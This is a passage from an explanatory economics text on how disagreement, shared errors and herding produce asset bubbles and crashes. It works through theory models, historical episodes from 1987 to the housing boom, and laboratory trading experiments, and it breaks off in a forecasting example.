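In Miller's example, the buyers believe the share is worth what they paid. Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* that a price can rise above what anyone thinks the share is worth.

In their example, a share pays either one dollar or nothing each period, and investors value a dollar one period away at 75 cents. Nobody can sell short. Two groups of investors are each rich enough to buy every share. Both know the share's full history, but they disagree about what usually follows a dividend.

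| Last period | Chance of a dividend next, according to group 1 | According to group 2 | Value to group 1 if held forever | Value to group 2 if held forever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dividend | 1/2 | 1/3 | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| Dividend | 1/3 | 3/4 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

Group 2 always puts a higher value on holding the share forever, yet group 1 sometimes buys it, and the price rises above both groups' valuations. Suppose the share has just paid no dividend and its price is 1.45 dollars, which is group 2's valuation. Group 1 thinks a dividend is fairly likely next time, and knows that group 2 will then pay 1.91. Buying now to sell after the next dividend is worth 1.75 to group 1, so it bids the price up. Group 2 then realizes that it can sell to group 1 for at least 1.75 whenever the dividends stop, which raises what it will pay after a dividend to about 2.03.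 Each group's higher bid raises what the other will pay, until the price settles at 1.85 after no dividend and 2.08 after a dividend.

Buyers pay extra for the chance to sell later to someone more optimistic. This extra would vanish if the two groups agreed. Harrison and Kreps measure overpricing by comparing the price with the highest value that any investor puts on the share's income, so they don't need to know its fundamental value, which nobody can look up. However, they assume that investors know what the price will be in every future situation, which they call a "heroic assumption".

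Shares in this example change hands each time a dividend follows a period without one, or the reverse, so the same disagreement produces both the high price and the trading. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, modelled this link with disagreement that comes from overconfidence. Two groups of investors see the same two streams of information about a company, but each trusts a different stream too much. Their opinions repeatedly diverge and cross, and the owners sell whenever the other group becomes more optimistic than they are. If trading costs nothing, each sale earns very little, but sales are so frequent that the right to resell is worth a lot. The bubble grows with overconfidence and with the volatility of the business, since both widen the gap between opinions.

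In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, a tax on trading sharply reduces trading where costs were previously low, but a tax of more than 1 percent shrinks such a bubble by only about a tenth. This is because owners respond by waiting for a much more optimistic buyer, so they earn more on each sale. The result fits the housing market, where bubbles happen even though buying and selling is expensive.

Xiong (2013), in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, points out that this kind of bubble doesn't require investors to be too optimistic on average. Investors whose average opinion is exactly right can produce a large bubble if they keep taking turns being the most optimistic. The theory therefore directly challenges the idea that prices are accurate whenever investors' errors cancel out.

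### What the pessimists know comes out late

Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein's *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes* (2003) also uses disagreement and limits on short selling to explain crashes. In their model, pessimists who can't sell short drop out of the market, and the price doesn't fully reflect what they know until the optimists start selling.

In a made-up example, two groups of investors each know something useful about a share, so the best estimate of its value is the average of their opinions. The first group thinks it is worth 120 dollars. The second group's estimate is equally likely to be 90 or 50, and that group has sold its shares and left. Arbitrageurs, professional traders who can sell short, know that the second group is pessimistic but not how pessimistic. Their best guess of its estimate is 70, so they keep the price at 95, halfway between 70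 and 120. Public news then raises or lowers the first group's estimate by 40 dollars.

| News | What the second group does | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Stays out, whatever it thinks | $115 | +$20 |
| Bad, and the second group thinks 90 | Starts buying | $85 | −$10 |
| Bad, and the second group thinks 50 | Stays out | $65 | −$30 |

Good and bad news are equally likely and the average price change is zero, but the largest change is a fall. The bad news justifies a fall of 20 dollars. The price falls by another 10 because the arbitrageurs see that nobody wants to buy at 85 and learn how pessimistic the second group was all along. In this model a crash makes the price more accurate, whereas in LeBaron's simulations prices often fall well below fundamental value.

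Returns like these are negatively skewed, meaning that the largest moves tend to be falls. The American stock market as a whole behaves this way. Chen, Hong and Stein (1999), in *Forecasting Crashes*, note that nine of the ten largest one-day moves in the S&P 500 since 1947 were falls, and the one rise came two days after the crash of October 1987. Several theories predict this pattern, but Hong and Stein's differs in predicting that the skew should be most negative after heavy trading. Heavy trading is a sign of disagreement, and the wider the disagreement, the more likely it is that some pessimists have dropped out with their information still hidden.

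Chen and colleagues tested this on shares listed on the New York and American stock exchanges, using data from 1962 onward. They compared each company's trading over six months with its own trend, then measured how skewed its daily returns were over the next six months. Companies whose trading had risen most above trend clearly had more negative skewness afterward. So did companies whose prices had risen over the previous three years, which fits the simpler idea that a bubble has further to fall the longer it has been growing. The data for the whole market covered fewer than 70 separate half-years, and the effect of trading there had the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant.

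The authors don't regard this as a tight test, because trading volume also rises when trading becomes cheaper. The test also doesn't predict when a crash will come, since skewness only describes the shape of returns.

### Quiet bubbles

Some bubbles form without heavy trading. In *Quiet Bubbles*, Hong and Sraer (2011) argue that the bubble in mortgage debt from 2003 to 2007 had high prices, but that those prices were steady and trading was light because a lender can't be repaid more than the borrower owes.

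Suppose a house secures a loan that promises to pay 100 dollars. An optimist thinks the house will be worth 300 and a pessimist thinks 150. They value the owner's stake very differently, at 200 and 50, but both expect the loan to be repaid in full, so they have little reason to trade it. If their estimates for the house later fall to 110 and 60, the loan is worth 100 to the optimist and 60 to the pessimist, and they have a reason to trade. Hong and Sraer think this is why trading and volatility in mortgage debt jumped only when the crisis began in 2007.

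Their model treats the average level of optimism and the spread of opinions as separate quantities. When investors become more optimistic overall, shares become more overpriced but people trade them just as much. Debt also becomes more overpriced, but its trading and volatility fall because everyone comes to see it as safe. The debt bubble grows out of shared error, with little disagreement about what the debt will pay.

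Quiet bubbles can also form when opinions differ widely, provided investors can borrow cheaply. The most optimistic investors then buy most of the supply at the start and never meet anyone willing to pay more. Hong and Sraer's example is a division of the insurer AIG that insured about 50 billion dollars of subprime mortgage debt against default. According to the journalist Michael Lewis, whose account they rely on, the division's head didn't believe that house prices could fall nationwide at once. Betting against this debt was difficult until about 2006.

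Hong and Sraer's evidence on trading is thin. These securities trade privately, so they used anecdotes and the trading of financial companies' shares as a substitute. But if they are right, neither trading volume nor steady prices can show whether investors agree or whether a bubble is under way. In an earlier draft, they suggest that banks and regulators missed this bubble because it was quiet.

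### Where the two theories meet

Miller's theory is about how widely opinions are spread, and the theory of wise crowds is about whether errors are independent. Both can be right about the same price:

price − fundamental value = shared error + optimists' premium

In Miller's example the shared error is zero and the premium is 10 dollars. Suppose an overoptimistic report leads all 100 investors to add 15 dollars to their valuations. The price rises to 125 dollars, which includes 15 of shared error and 10 of premium. If the pessimists sell 25 borrowed shares, the price falls to the average valuation of 115 dollars, but the share is still worth 100. Making short selling easier can remove the premium but does little about a shared error, because it works only if some investors disagree with the rest.

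Disagreement should therefore inflate prices most when short selling is difficult and a company's future is hard to judge, as with a newly listed company that has few shares on the market and operates in a new industry. Shared error should matter more for assets that are easy to sell short, such as shares of very large companies, and for debt that everyone considers safe.

The balance can also shift during a bubble. Early on, opinions differ widely and the premium grows. As the price rises, pessimists sell, so the remaining owners have increasingly similar views even if investors in general disagree as much as ever. Mauboussin and Callahan count this as a diversity breakdown too. The remaining owners may also share an error. Surveys described by Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) show that investors tend to expect recent price rises to continue, as they did during the internet bubble.

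A bubble built on disagreement can end in several ways. The supply of shares can increase, which Xiong lists as a common weakness of bubbles. In Miller's example, doubling the number of shares lowers the price from 110 to 100 without anyone changing their mind. Investors can also start to agree, perhaps because the company has built up a record. The price falls to 102.50 when valuations narrow to between 95 and 105, so in this case less disagreement makes the price more accurate.

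The theories conflict over trading volume before a crash. Hong and Stein expect heavy trading, while trading in LeBaron's simulated market often reaches a low just before the price collapses. The results for individual American companies favor Hong and Stein, but those results concern lopsided daily returns, not the collapse of a whole market.

### If something makes opinions more alike

Anything that leads investors to similar conclusions, such as a report they all read or an AI model they all ask, affects both parts of the mispricing. If investors in a large market have a typical error of s and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the averaging formula gives a typical shared error of s × √ρ. The spread of opinions around their average is s × √(1 − ρ). For a given s, a higher correlation therefore enlarges the shared error and narrows the spread.

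The table below assumes that each investor is typically off by 20 dollars, errors follow a bell curve, a quarter of investors can hold all the shares, and nobody sells short. The optimists' premium is then about two thirds of the spread.

| Error correlation ρ | Optimists' premium | Typical shared error | Chance that the price is over $30 too high | Chance that the price is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
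| 0 | $13.5 | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | $12.8 | $6.3 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | $9.5 | $14.1 | 7% | 25% |
| 0.9 | $4.3 | $19.0 | 9% | 41% |

When errors are independent, every share is overpriced by the same moderate amount. As errors become more alike, the average overpricing falls by two thirds, but large mistakes become much more common. Some shares can also be too cheap, which never happens when errors are independent. If short selling were easy, the average overpricing would be small to begin with, and more similar errors would only make the shared error larger.

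The calculation holds each investor's accuracy fixed. If a shared source of information also made everyone more accurate, both parts of the mispricing could shrink. The two cases would look similar from outside, because forecasts would move closer together whether or not accuracy improved. Trading might also fall in both, since buyers pay for the chance to resell only if they expect someone else to become more optimistic than themselves.

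## Do past bubbles and crashes show a loss of diversity?

If crashes follow a loss of diversity, investors' opinions or trades should have become unusually alike before past crashes. Enough evidence exists to check this for four episodes: the crash of October 1987, the sudden losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007, the dot-com boom, and the American housing and credit boom that ended in 2007. In October 1987 and August 2007, groups of investors followed similar trading rules, although their opinions about the market weren't especially alike. The dot-com boom fits the rival theory, in which disagreement inflates prices. The housing boom is the best example of a widely shared error about value.

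### October 1987: many funds with the same rule

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. President Reagan appointed a task force, better known as the Brady Commission, to find out why. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) gave a technique called portfolio insurance a leading role in the crash.

Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling shares as prices fall and buying them as prices rise, to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. No insurer is involved. Suppose a fund has 110 million dollars and a floor of 100 million. A simple version of the rule is to hold shares worth five times the gap between the fund's value and its floor, which means 50 million in shares and 60 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth 45 million and the gap shrinks to 5 million.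 The fund should now hold only 25 million in shares, so it sells 20 million.

The insurers' computer models were more elaborate, but the Brady Commission found that a typical one required selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. Most insurers sold index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a basket of shares at a later date, because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares themselves.

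Portfolio insurance spread like a fashion, according to the economist Robert Shiller, who counted six references to it in business periodicals in 1985 and 41 in 1986 (Shiller 1988, *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*). Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled in 1987 and reached 60 to 90 billion dollars, or roughly 2 percent of the value of American shares. Pension funds that adopted it typically bought more stock as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

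In the week before the crash, a bad trade report pushed up interest rates, and a proposed tax change pushed down the shares of takeover candidates. By Friday the market had fallen about 10 percent. Insured funds should have sold at least 12 billion dollars' worth of shares by then, but they had sold less than 4 billion. Other traders could see that the funds were behind, so some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply. On Monday the insured funds sold nearly 2 billion dollars of shares and 4 billion of futures.

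The table shows what large institutions did on the New York Stock Exchange that day, in millions of dollars, according to the Brady Commission. It leaves out futures, individuals and some large brokers.

| Type of investor | Sold | Bought | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers | 1,748 | 449 | −1,299 |
| Short-term traders | 1,751 | 1,316 | −435 |
| Mutual funds | 2,168 | 1,947 | −221 |
| Other pension funds | 875 | 1,481 | +606 |
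| Other financial institutions | 1,416 | 2,691 | +1,275 |

Pension funds without insurance bought more than they sold, while insured ones sold heavily. Company insiders' purchases were also unusually high that month, and their sales unusually low, according to a study of more than 6,000 firms cited in Peter Fortune's 1993 review of the evidence in the *New England Economic Review*. So some investors did hold other views, but they didn't buy enough to stop the fall.

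Investors weren't united in optimism beforehand either. Shiller sent questionnaires right after the crash and got answers from 605 individuals and 284 institutions. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said that in the days before it, they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929. Only 5.5 percent of the institutions said they used portfolio insurance.

The insured funds did share an assumption about trading. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, explains that portfolio insurance relies on low trading costs and on prices that move without jumps. In the example above, the fund stays above its floor only if it can sell as the price falls. If the price fell by 22.6 percent before the fund could sell anything, the fund would lose 11.3 million dollars and end up below the floor. Each fund could reasonably expect to find buyers for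 its own shares, but the funds couldn't all sell at once. The Brady Commission called this an "illusion of liquidity".

### How 2 percent of the market could move the rest

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, proposed that such a small group could cause so large a fall because investors learn from prices. When a price drops, other investors can't tell whether the sellers have bad news or are following a rule.

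A price can fall much further when buyers don't know that the sellers are following a rule. Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars, insurers start selling, and buyers will buy only at 2 dollars below what they think a share is worth. If they know the insurers are following a rule, they still think it is worth 100 dollars, and the price falls to 98. If they don't know, they may lower their estimate by 80 cents for every dollar the price falls. The price then has to fall to 90 dollars to be 2 dollars below their new estimate of 92.

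The falling price also makes the insurers sell more. Suppose buyers who know what is going on need an extra 10 cents of discount to absorb the additional sales that follow each dollar of decline, and uninformed buyers need more. The price then falls about 2.20 dollars in total if the buyers are informed, and 20 dollars if they aren't. If informed buyers needed an extra 20 cents, uninformed buyers would never find the price low enough, and it would keep falling until something else changed.

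Gennotte and Leland's full model can produce a sudden crash of this kind with relatively little insurance. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article critical of portfolio insurance, reports their finding that the price can fall 30 percent if 5 percent of the market is insured and nobody knows the insurers' plans. In this account, diversity is lost during the crash itself. Investors who had their own opinions of what shares were worth start taking their opinions from the price, which reflects a rule that has nothing to do with value.

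Leland's firm was the largest portfolio insurer at the time of the crash. In *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011), a review for the British government's Foresight project, he recalls that insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much on October 19 as they managed to. His firm's trader said that day that placing every order the program called for would send the futures market to zero.

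### The case against the insurance explanation

Fortune doubts that insurers and falling prices fed each other as the Brady Commission described. If they did, a fall in share prices should have made the insurers sell again, which would have lowered futures prices. Fortune cites a minute-by-minute study of October 19 by Santoni, who found that futures prices led share prices but not the other way round. Share trades were recorded late that day, which could have confused the order of events, but Fortune thinks the result stands unless someone shows that the delays were serious enough to overturn it.

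Another objection is that the crash was worldwide. The 22 stock markets studied by the economist Richard Roll never all fell in the same month between 1981 and September 1987, but they all fell that October. The American market fell less than most, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. But the fall could have spread from the United States. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988), in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, found that Japanese institutions were thinking above all about the drop in American prices. The timing doesn't settle whether the fall spread from the United States. London was already down 10 percent at midday on October 19, before New York opened, but portfolio insurers had sold heavily the previous Friday.

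Shiller objects that people have always sold to limit their losses. In his survey, 10.2 percent of institutions and 10.1 percent of wealthy individuals had some policy of this kind, so formal insurance was a small part of this behavior. Institutions that bought insurance might have sold without it. Shiller suspects that a more important change was that many people had become aware a crash was possible, and so decided one had begun when prices started to fall. That would also be a loss of diversity, since many people would have interpreted the same fall in the same way, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the trading records.

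Rising interest rates explain part of the previous week's decline, but nothing comparable explains Monday's. Fortune calculates that the rise in rates justified a fall of about 6.4 percent between Tuesday and Friday of that week, compared with an actual fall of about 10 percent.

The strongest evidence for the insurance explanation comes from Tuesday, October 20. The futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading at 12:15 p.m., which cut most of the insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The suspension had other effects, such as hiding the very low futures prices that had been frightening investors, so it isn't a clean test. But *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) also concludes that the selling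 was big enough to matter. It compares the one-sided selling in five crashes with institutions' routine large orders, adjusting for how actively each market trades, and finds that the crash sales were far outside the normal range. Its method predicts a large fall in 1987, though somewhat smaller than the actual one.

### August 2007: similar funds that didn't know it

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was an early warning that similar positions can cause losses. It held many seemingly unrelated bets, and at the start of 1998 it had more than $25 of debt for each dollar of its own. Other firms copied its bets. When the fund had to sell that year, those firms lost money and sold too, so bets that had rarely moved together suddenly did.

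In August 2007 something similar happened to funds that pick shares by computer. These funds buy shares that their models rate as cheap and sell short those rated as expensive, so their returns depend little on whether the market rises or falls. Their managers had studied much the same research, analyzed the same data and arrived at similar portfolios, although each firm kept its methods secret.

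Khandani and Lo (2007) couldn't see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. It lost 1.16 percent on August 7, 2.83 percent on August 8 and 2.86 percent on August 9, then gained 5.92 percent on August 10. With what Khandani and Lo thought was a realistic amount of borrowing, a fund using this strategy would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. The broad market ended the week slightly higher.

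Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. That pushed down the prices of shares the other funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds lost money and had to reduce their own positions, which made the losses worse. Returns had shrunk as more money went into these strategies, so the funds had been borrowing more to keep up their profits.

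This is an inference from prices, but it explains why the losses were so concentrated and why the strategy recovered so sharply on the Friday. The funds held similar opinions about thousands of small differences between shares, though there was no bubble and no shared view of the market. Outsiders could not easily see the overlap.

August 2007 is the closest precedent for investors who rely on the same AI model, because separately run programs converged on similar trades without copying one another. But borrowing caused much of the damage. A fund without debts could have held its positions until Friday, losing about 1 percent over the four days. So the episode is more relevant to AI systems that trade for heavily indebted funds than to savers who ask a chatbot about a stock.

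### The dot-com boom: disagreement and few shares to borrow

Internet shares behaved in almost the opposite way. Ofek and Richardson (2003) studied their rise and fall in *DotCom Mania*, and the figures here come from Xiong's summary. An index of internet shares rose nearly 1,000 percent between October 1998 and February 2000, then lost more than 80 percent by the end of 2000. At the peak, about 400 internet companies, most of them unprofitable, made up 6 percent of the value of the American stock market and 20 percent of its trading. Their shares therefore changed hands about four times as often as other shares.

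Heavy trading suggests that investors disagreed. Ofek and Richardson also found that pessimists had trouble acting on their views. Borrowing internet shares cost more than borrowing other shares, and option prices often implied a lower value for an internet company than its share price did. Traders should be able to profit from that gap by selling the share short and buying the equivalent position in options, so it usually lasts only if short selling is difficult.

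The clearest example came in early 2000, when the electronics company 3Com sold 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, a handheld computer maker, to the public. Investors bid so much for those shares that the 95 percent 3Com still owned was worth 23 billion dollars more than the whole of 3Com. The two prices couldn't both be right, whatever happened to Palm. Traders who noticed wanted to sell Palm short, but there were hardly any shares to borrow. The gap closed as short sales rose from less than 20 percent of Palm's tradable shares to 150 percent by July. Short sales can exceed 100 percent because a share can be lent, sold and lent again.

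The end of the boom also fits the disagreement theory. Founders and early backers of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before selling their shares. For many internet companies this period ended in early 2000, so insiders began to sell, more shares became available, and short selling became easier. Xiong thinks the companies' continuing losses probably mattered most, and rising interest rates may have contributed.

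Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that expensive technology shares made up more of hedge funds' reported shareholdings than of the market as a whole. The funds also cut back on individual stocks before those fell, which suggests that they knew the prices were too high and expected to get out in time. The reports leave out short positions, but the funds' returns showed the same exposure. Tiger Management, a large hedge fund that refused to buy technology shares, lost so many clients that it closed in the spring of 2000, just as it was being proved right. Hedge funds held similar positions to the public despite having quite different beliefs, so holdings alone would have made opinions seem more alike than they were.

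Not everyone agrees there was a bubble. Xiong cites Pastor and Veronesi, who argue that uncertainty about growth can justify very high prices. Suppose a share will pay 1 dollar next year and investors want a return of 10 percent. If they are sure the payment will grow by 6 percent a year, the share is worth 25 dollars. If they think growth is equally likely to be 3 or 9 percent, it is worth about 14 dollars in one case and 100 in the other, or 57 on average. If investors then learn that growth will be 3 percent, the price falls by three quarters, even though nobody made a mistake. This argument could explain high prices for internet companies in general, but not 3Com's price.

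A later bubble in China avoids this problem because the assets had a known value. Between 2005 and 2008, 18 Chinese companies issued put warrants, which gave their owners the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Share prices then rose so far above the fixed prices that nearly all the warrants were sure to expire worthless. Investors could look this up, yet they kept trading the warrants at high prices. On average, they traded more than three times the total supply each day, and one warrant sold for more than the most it could ever pay. China banned short selling at the time. Xiong, who studied the episode with Yu, reports that average prices sank gradually toward the end instead of crashing. Investors with the same facts still paid too much, presumably because they hoped to resell.

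### The housing boom: a shared mistake about risk

American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 25 percent by 2010. The mistake about mortgage debt was more dangerous than the one about house prices. Banks combined thousands of mortgages and sold securities backed by the payments, and the safest of these lost money only after the others had been wiped out. Their safety depended on whether many borrowers would default at the same time.

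Suppose a security is backed by 1,000 mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and loses money only if more than 100 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in a billion. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that house prices fall across the country. If they fall, 30 percent of borrowers default, and otherwise only about 2 percent do. The average chance of default is still 5 percent, but the security now loses money one time in ten. A model could be right about each borrower's chance of default and still be very wrong about the security's risk because it underestimated how closely defaults move together.

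Most investors didn't do this calculation themselves. They relied on a few rating agencies, whose models used similar data from a period when house prices had not fallen nationwide. An error in those models therefore affected many portfolios. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

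The agencies also earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and bankers earned bonuses for selling them, so some of these people may have known better. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. They compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities with those of lawyers and of analysts who followed other industries. People who expected a crash should have sold their homes, moved somewhere smaller or put off buying. The managers were no more likely to do any of these things than the comparison groups, and some groups of them aggressively increased their exposure to housing. People have reasons besides money for keeping a home, but the managers weren't selling their second homes either, which are easier to give up. Because the study covered mid-level managers, it is weak evidence about top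 executives, who may have had other information.

There were also few people to take the other side of trades in what Hong and Sraer call a quiet bubble. Investment banks had borrowed about 30 dollars for each dollar of their own, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of their assets could ruin them. Once prices fell, they had to sell too.

The housing boom fits the theory of shared errors best. Many investors believed that house prices wouldn't fall everywhere at once, partly because they relied on the same few models. But the boom doesn't show that opinions had become more alike than in earlier years, because nobody has a comparable record of what bankers thought about house prices in the 1990s.

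### What a handful of crashes can't prove

Every episode above is famous because it ended badly. Xiong uses an older definition of a bubble by the historian Charles Kindleberger, "an upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes", which excludes booms that didn't end in a collapse. Case studies also leave out any periods when investors agreed closely and nothing happened.

Suppose that opinions were unusually alike in 30 of the past 100 years, and that there were five crashes, four of them in those 30 years. Someone who studied only the crashes would find that opinions had been alike in four out of five. But anyone who sold shares whenever opinions looked alike would have been wrong 26 times out of 30. The theory that crashes follow a loss of diversity could still be right, since they would be about nine times as likely in those 30 years as in the others. Working that out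 requires counting the years without crashes too.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) identifies 40 cases since the 1920s in which the share prices of an American industry at least doubled within two years. Only 21 of these rises were followed by a crash of 40 percent or more within the next two years.

It is harder to count how often a loss of diversity precedes a crash, because that requires a measure of diversity in ordinary times. Kritzman and colleagues (2011), in *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk*, measured how much of the movement in American shares came from a few common influences, and found that most large falls followed a jump in this measure. This doesn't show how often a jump was followed by a crash. The measure also tracks how closely prices move together, not how alike investors' opinions are.

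There is even less evidence on beliefs. Shiller surveyed people after the crash about what they had been thinking before it, and they may have remembered more worry than they had felt. No earlier survey measured how many investors think about 1929 in an ordinary week, either. For the dot-com and housing booms, researchers had to infer beliefs from shareholdings and home purchases.

The October 1987 crash also happened only once, so researchers can't rerun it without the portfolio insurers. In laboratory markets, they can repeat the same setup with different traders. Shiller mentions early experiments by the economist Vernon Smith and colleagues in which the rules and the value of the asset never changed, and bubbles appeared in some runs but not in others.

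## What do experiments with human traders show?

In a laboratory, economists can set a share's fundamental value, so they don't have to guess whether a high price is a bubble. Most of these experiments follow the design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Traders start with some cash and shares, and trade with one another for fifteen periods. At the end of each period, every share pays the same random dividend, and everyone knows the odds. The traders keep the money they make.

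Suppose each dividend is equally likely to be 0 or 20 cents. A share with fifteen dividends to come is worth $1.50 on average, falling to $1.40 after the first dividend and 10 cents before the last. With six dividends left, the share can pay at most $1.20, so buying it for $1.50 makes sense only for someone who expects to resell it.

Prices rose above fundamental value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 experiments that Smith and colleagues ran. Other economists have repeated the design many times. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers.

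Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. In *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, Porter and Smith argue that only experience shared by the same group reliably brings prices to fundamental value. This is consistent with the idea that markets do best when opinions differ, because these traders all have the same facts and so have no scattered information to pool. They disagree about how much other people will pay later, and trading together teaches them to expect the same, correct price.

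### Professionals and students

Expectations about other people may also explain why professional traders do better. In *Trading by Professional Traders*, Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues (2020) ran a version of this market with 56 traders and portfolio managers from London and 56 undergraduates, in groups of eight. The students produced the usual bubble, with an average gap of 39.2 percent between price and fundamental value. The professionals' prices stayed fairly close to fundamental value, with an average gap of 22.5 percent. The difference is only just statistically significant, and one of the seven professional groups priced the share less accurately than six of the seven student groups.

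The students scored slightly higher than the professionals on an IQ test. Everyone also played a game in which each person picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to average 50, your best pick is about 33. If you expect them to work that out too, your best pick is lower, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all pick 0. The professionals picked 22.6 on average, and the students picked 37.6.

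Cipriani and colleagues then had each person pick all eight numbers alone, so nobody had to guess what others would do. Eleven professionals and ten students found the perfect answer, eight zeros. In the earlier group game, those eleven professionals had averaged about 12 and those ten students about 27. The two groups understood the game equally well but expected different things of their opponents. Similarly, a trader who thinks others will overpay has a reason to buy an overpriced share. The comparison between professionals and students isn't perfect, because the professionals played for ten times as much money.

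### Ethnically mixed and uniform markets

Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, tested whether the ethnic mix of a market affects its prices. They recruited 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America (Singapore and Kingsville, Texas, according to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*) and randomly assigned them to 30 markets of six traders. In 16 markets, all six came from the largest local ethnic group, and in the other 14, at least one came from a minority.

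The traders saw one another in a waiting room before going to separate cubicles. Everyone received the same information, which was enough to calculate the share's true value. They said what they would pay in ten imaginary situations, then traded for real money over ten rounds. Their screens listed every bid, offer and sale, but not who had made it.

Before trading, people in the two kinds of market priced shares equally well. Once trading began, prices in the mixed markets scored 58 percent higher on a measure of fit to true values, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't mean that the pricing errors were 58 percent smaller. The mixed markets scored about 0.3 higher at both sites, though prices were much more accurate at one site than at the other.

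Trading made prices more accurate in the mixed markets and less accurate in the uniform ones. Apfelbaum said in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the paper "speaks more to the perils of homogeneity than the virtues of diversity". Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept other people's offers, especially offers to sell at inflated prices. Prices also fell further when bubbles burst in those markets.

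Levine and colleagues also report that traders' errors were more alike in the uniform markets. This result is the closest to the theory of shared error, but it has the weakest evidence. If ethnic mix made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance nearly 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5 percent.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about diversity of opinion, because it varied traders' ethnicity and gave everyone the same information. Levine and colleagues think people trust the judgment of their own ethnic group and so check its prices less carefully, while the presence of an outsider makes everyone more careful. They infer this from the offers people accepted and don't report a direct measure of trust. If they are right, the mixed markets benefited because traders were more willing to doubt a price, which has more to do with independence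 than with disagreement.

The same team ran both the Singapore experiment and its replication in Texas. No other team appears to have repeated it, so a result from 30 small markets still needs an independent check.

### How often professionals ignore their own information

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found a way to observe whether traders were relying on one another, which Levine and colleagues had to infer from accepted offers. They put 32 finance professionals, mostly analysts and traders, into a market based on Avery and Zemsky's model, in which people trade one at a time and the price adjusts after each trade. Before receiving a private hint about the share's value, each participant had to say what they would do if the hint was good and what they would do if it was bad. Anyone who gave the same answer to both was ignoring the hint.

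Traders never benefit from copying others in the first version of the market, but they sometimes do in the second, where it is unclear whether anything has happened to the company. The table's figures for the first version come from the trade magazine Investment Executive. Those for the second come from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, in which Hansen and Lee (2025) later ran the same test on AI models.

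| What participants planned to do | Copying never pays | Copying can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the hint, good or bad | 46% | 51% |
| Follow one hint, stay out on the other | 20% | 20% |
| Make the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 12% |
| Stay out whatever the hint | 12% | 17% |

Investment Executive describes the 19 percent as people following the herd, but this group also includes people who traded against the crowd. Cipriani and Guarino found that when copying couldn't be profitable, herding was rare and some participants bet against the crowd. When copying could be profitable, nobody bet against the crowd and herding increased, though by less than the theory implies. The total share of people who ignored their hint and traded, whether with or against the crowd, fell.

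A bigger problem was that people stayed out of the market. In the second version, 17 percent of plans were not to trade on either hint, and another 20 percent were to trade on only one. The rest of the market can't learn a hint from someone who doesn't trade, so private information can be lost even when nobody copies anyone. Cipriani and Guarino found that people staying out made prices less informative.

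Other experiments also suggest that people herd less than the popular image of markets implies. In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Park and Sgroi, 2016), most of the herding came from traders whose information gave them good reason to herd. Cipriani and colleagues mention an experiment without a moving price, closer to the original cascade model, in which finance professionals relied on their own information more than students did and so fell into fewer cascades.

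### When better forecasters make a worse average

Seeing other people's published forecasts can make each person's forecast more accurate but the average forecast less accurate, as the public signal can in Morris and Shin's model. In a made-up example, four people forecast, one after another, the earnings of a company that will earn 100 cents a share. In the last column, each person after the first moves halfway from their own estimate to the average of the forecasts already published.

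| | Own estimate | Forecast after seeing the others |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 110 | 110 |
| Second person | 90 | 100 |
| Third person | 105 | 105 |
| Fourth person | 95 | 100 |
| Typical individual error | 7.5 | 3.75 |
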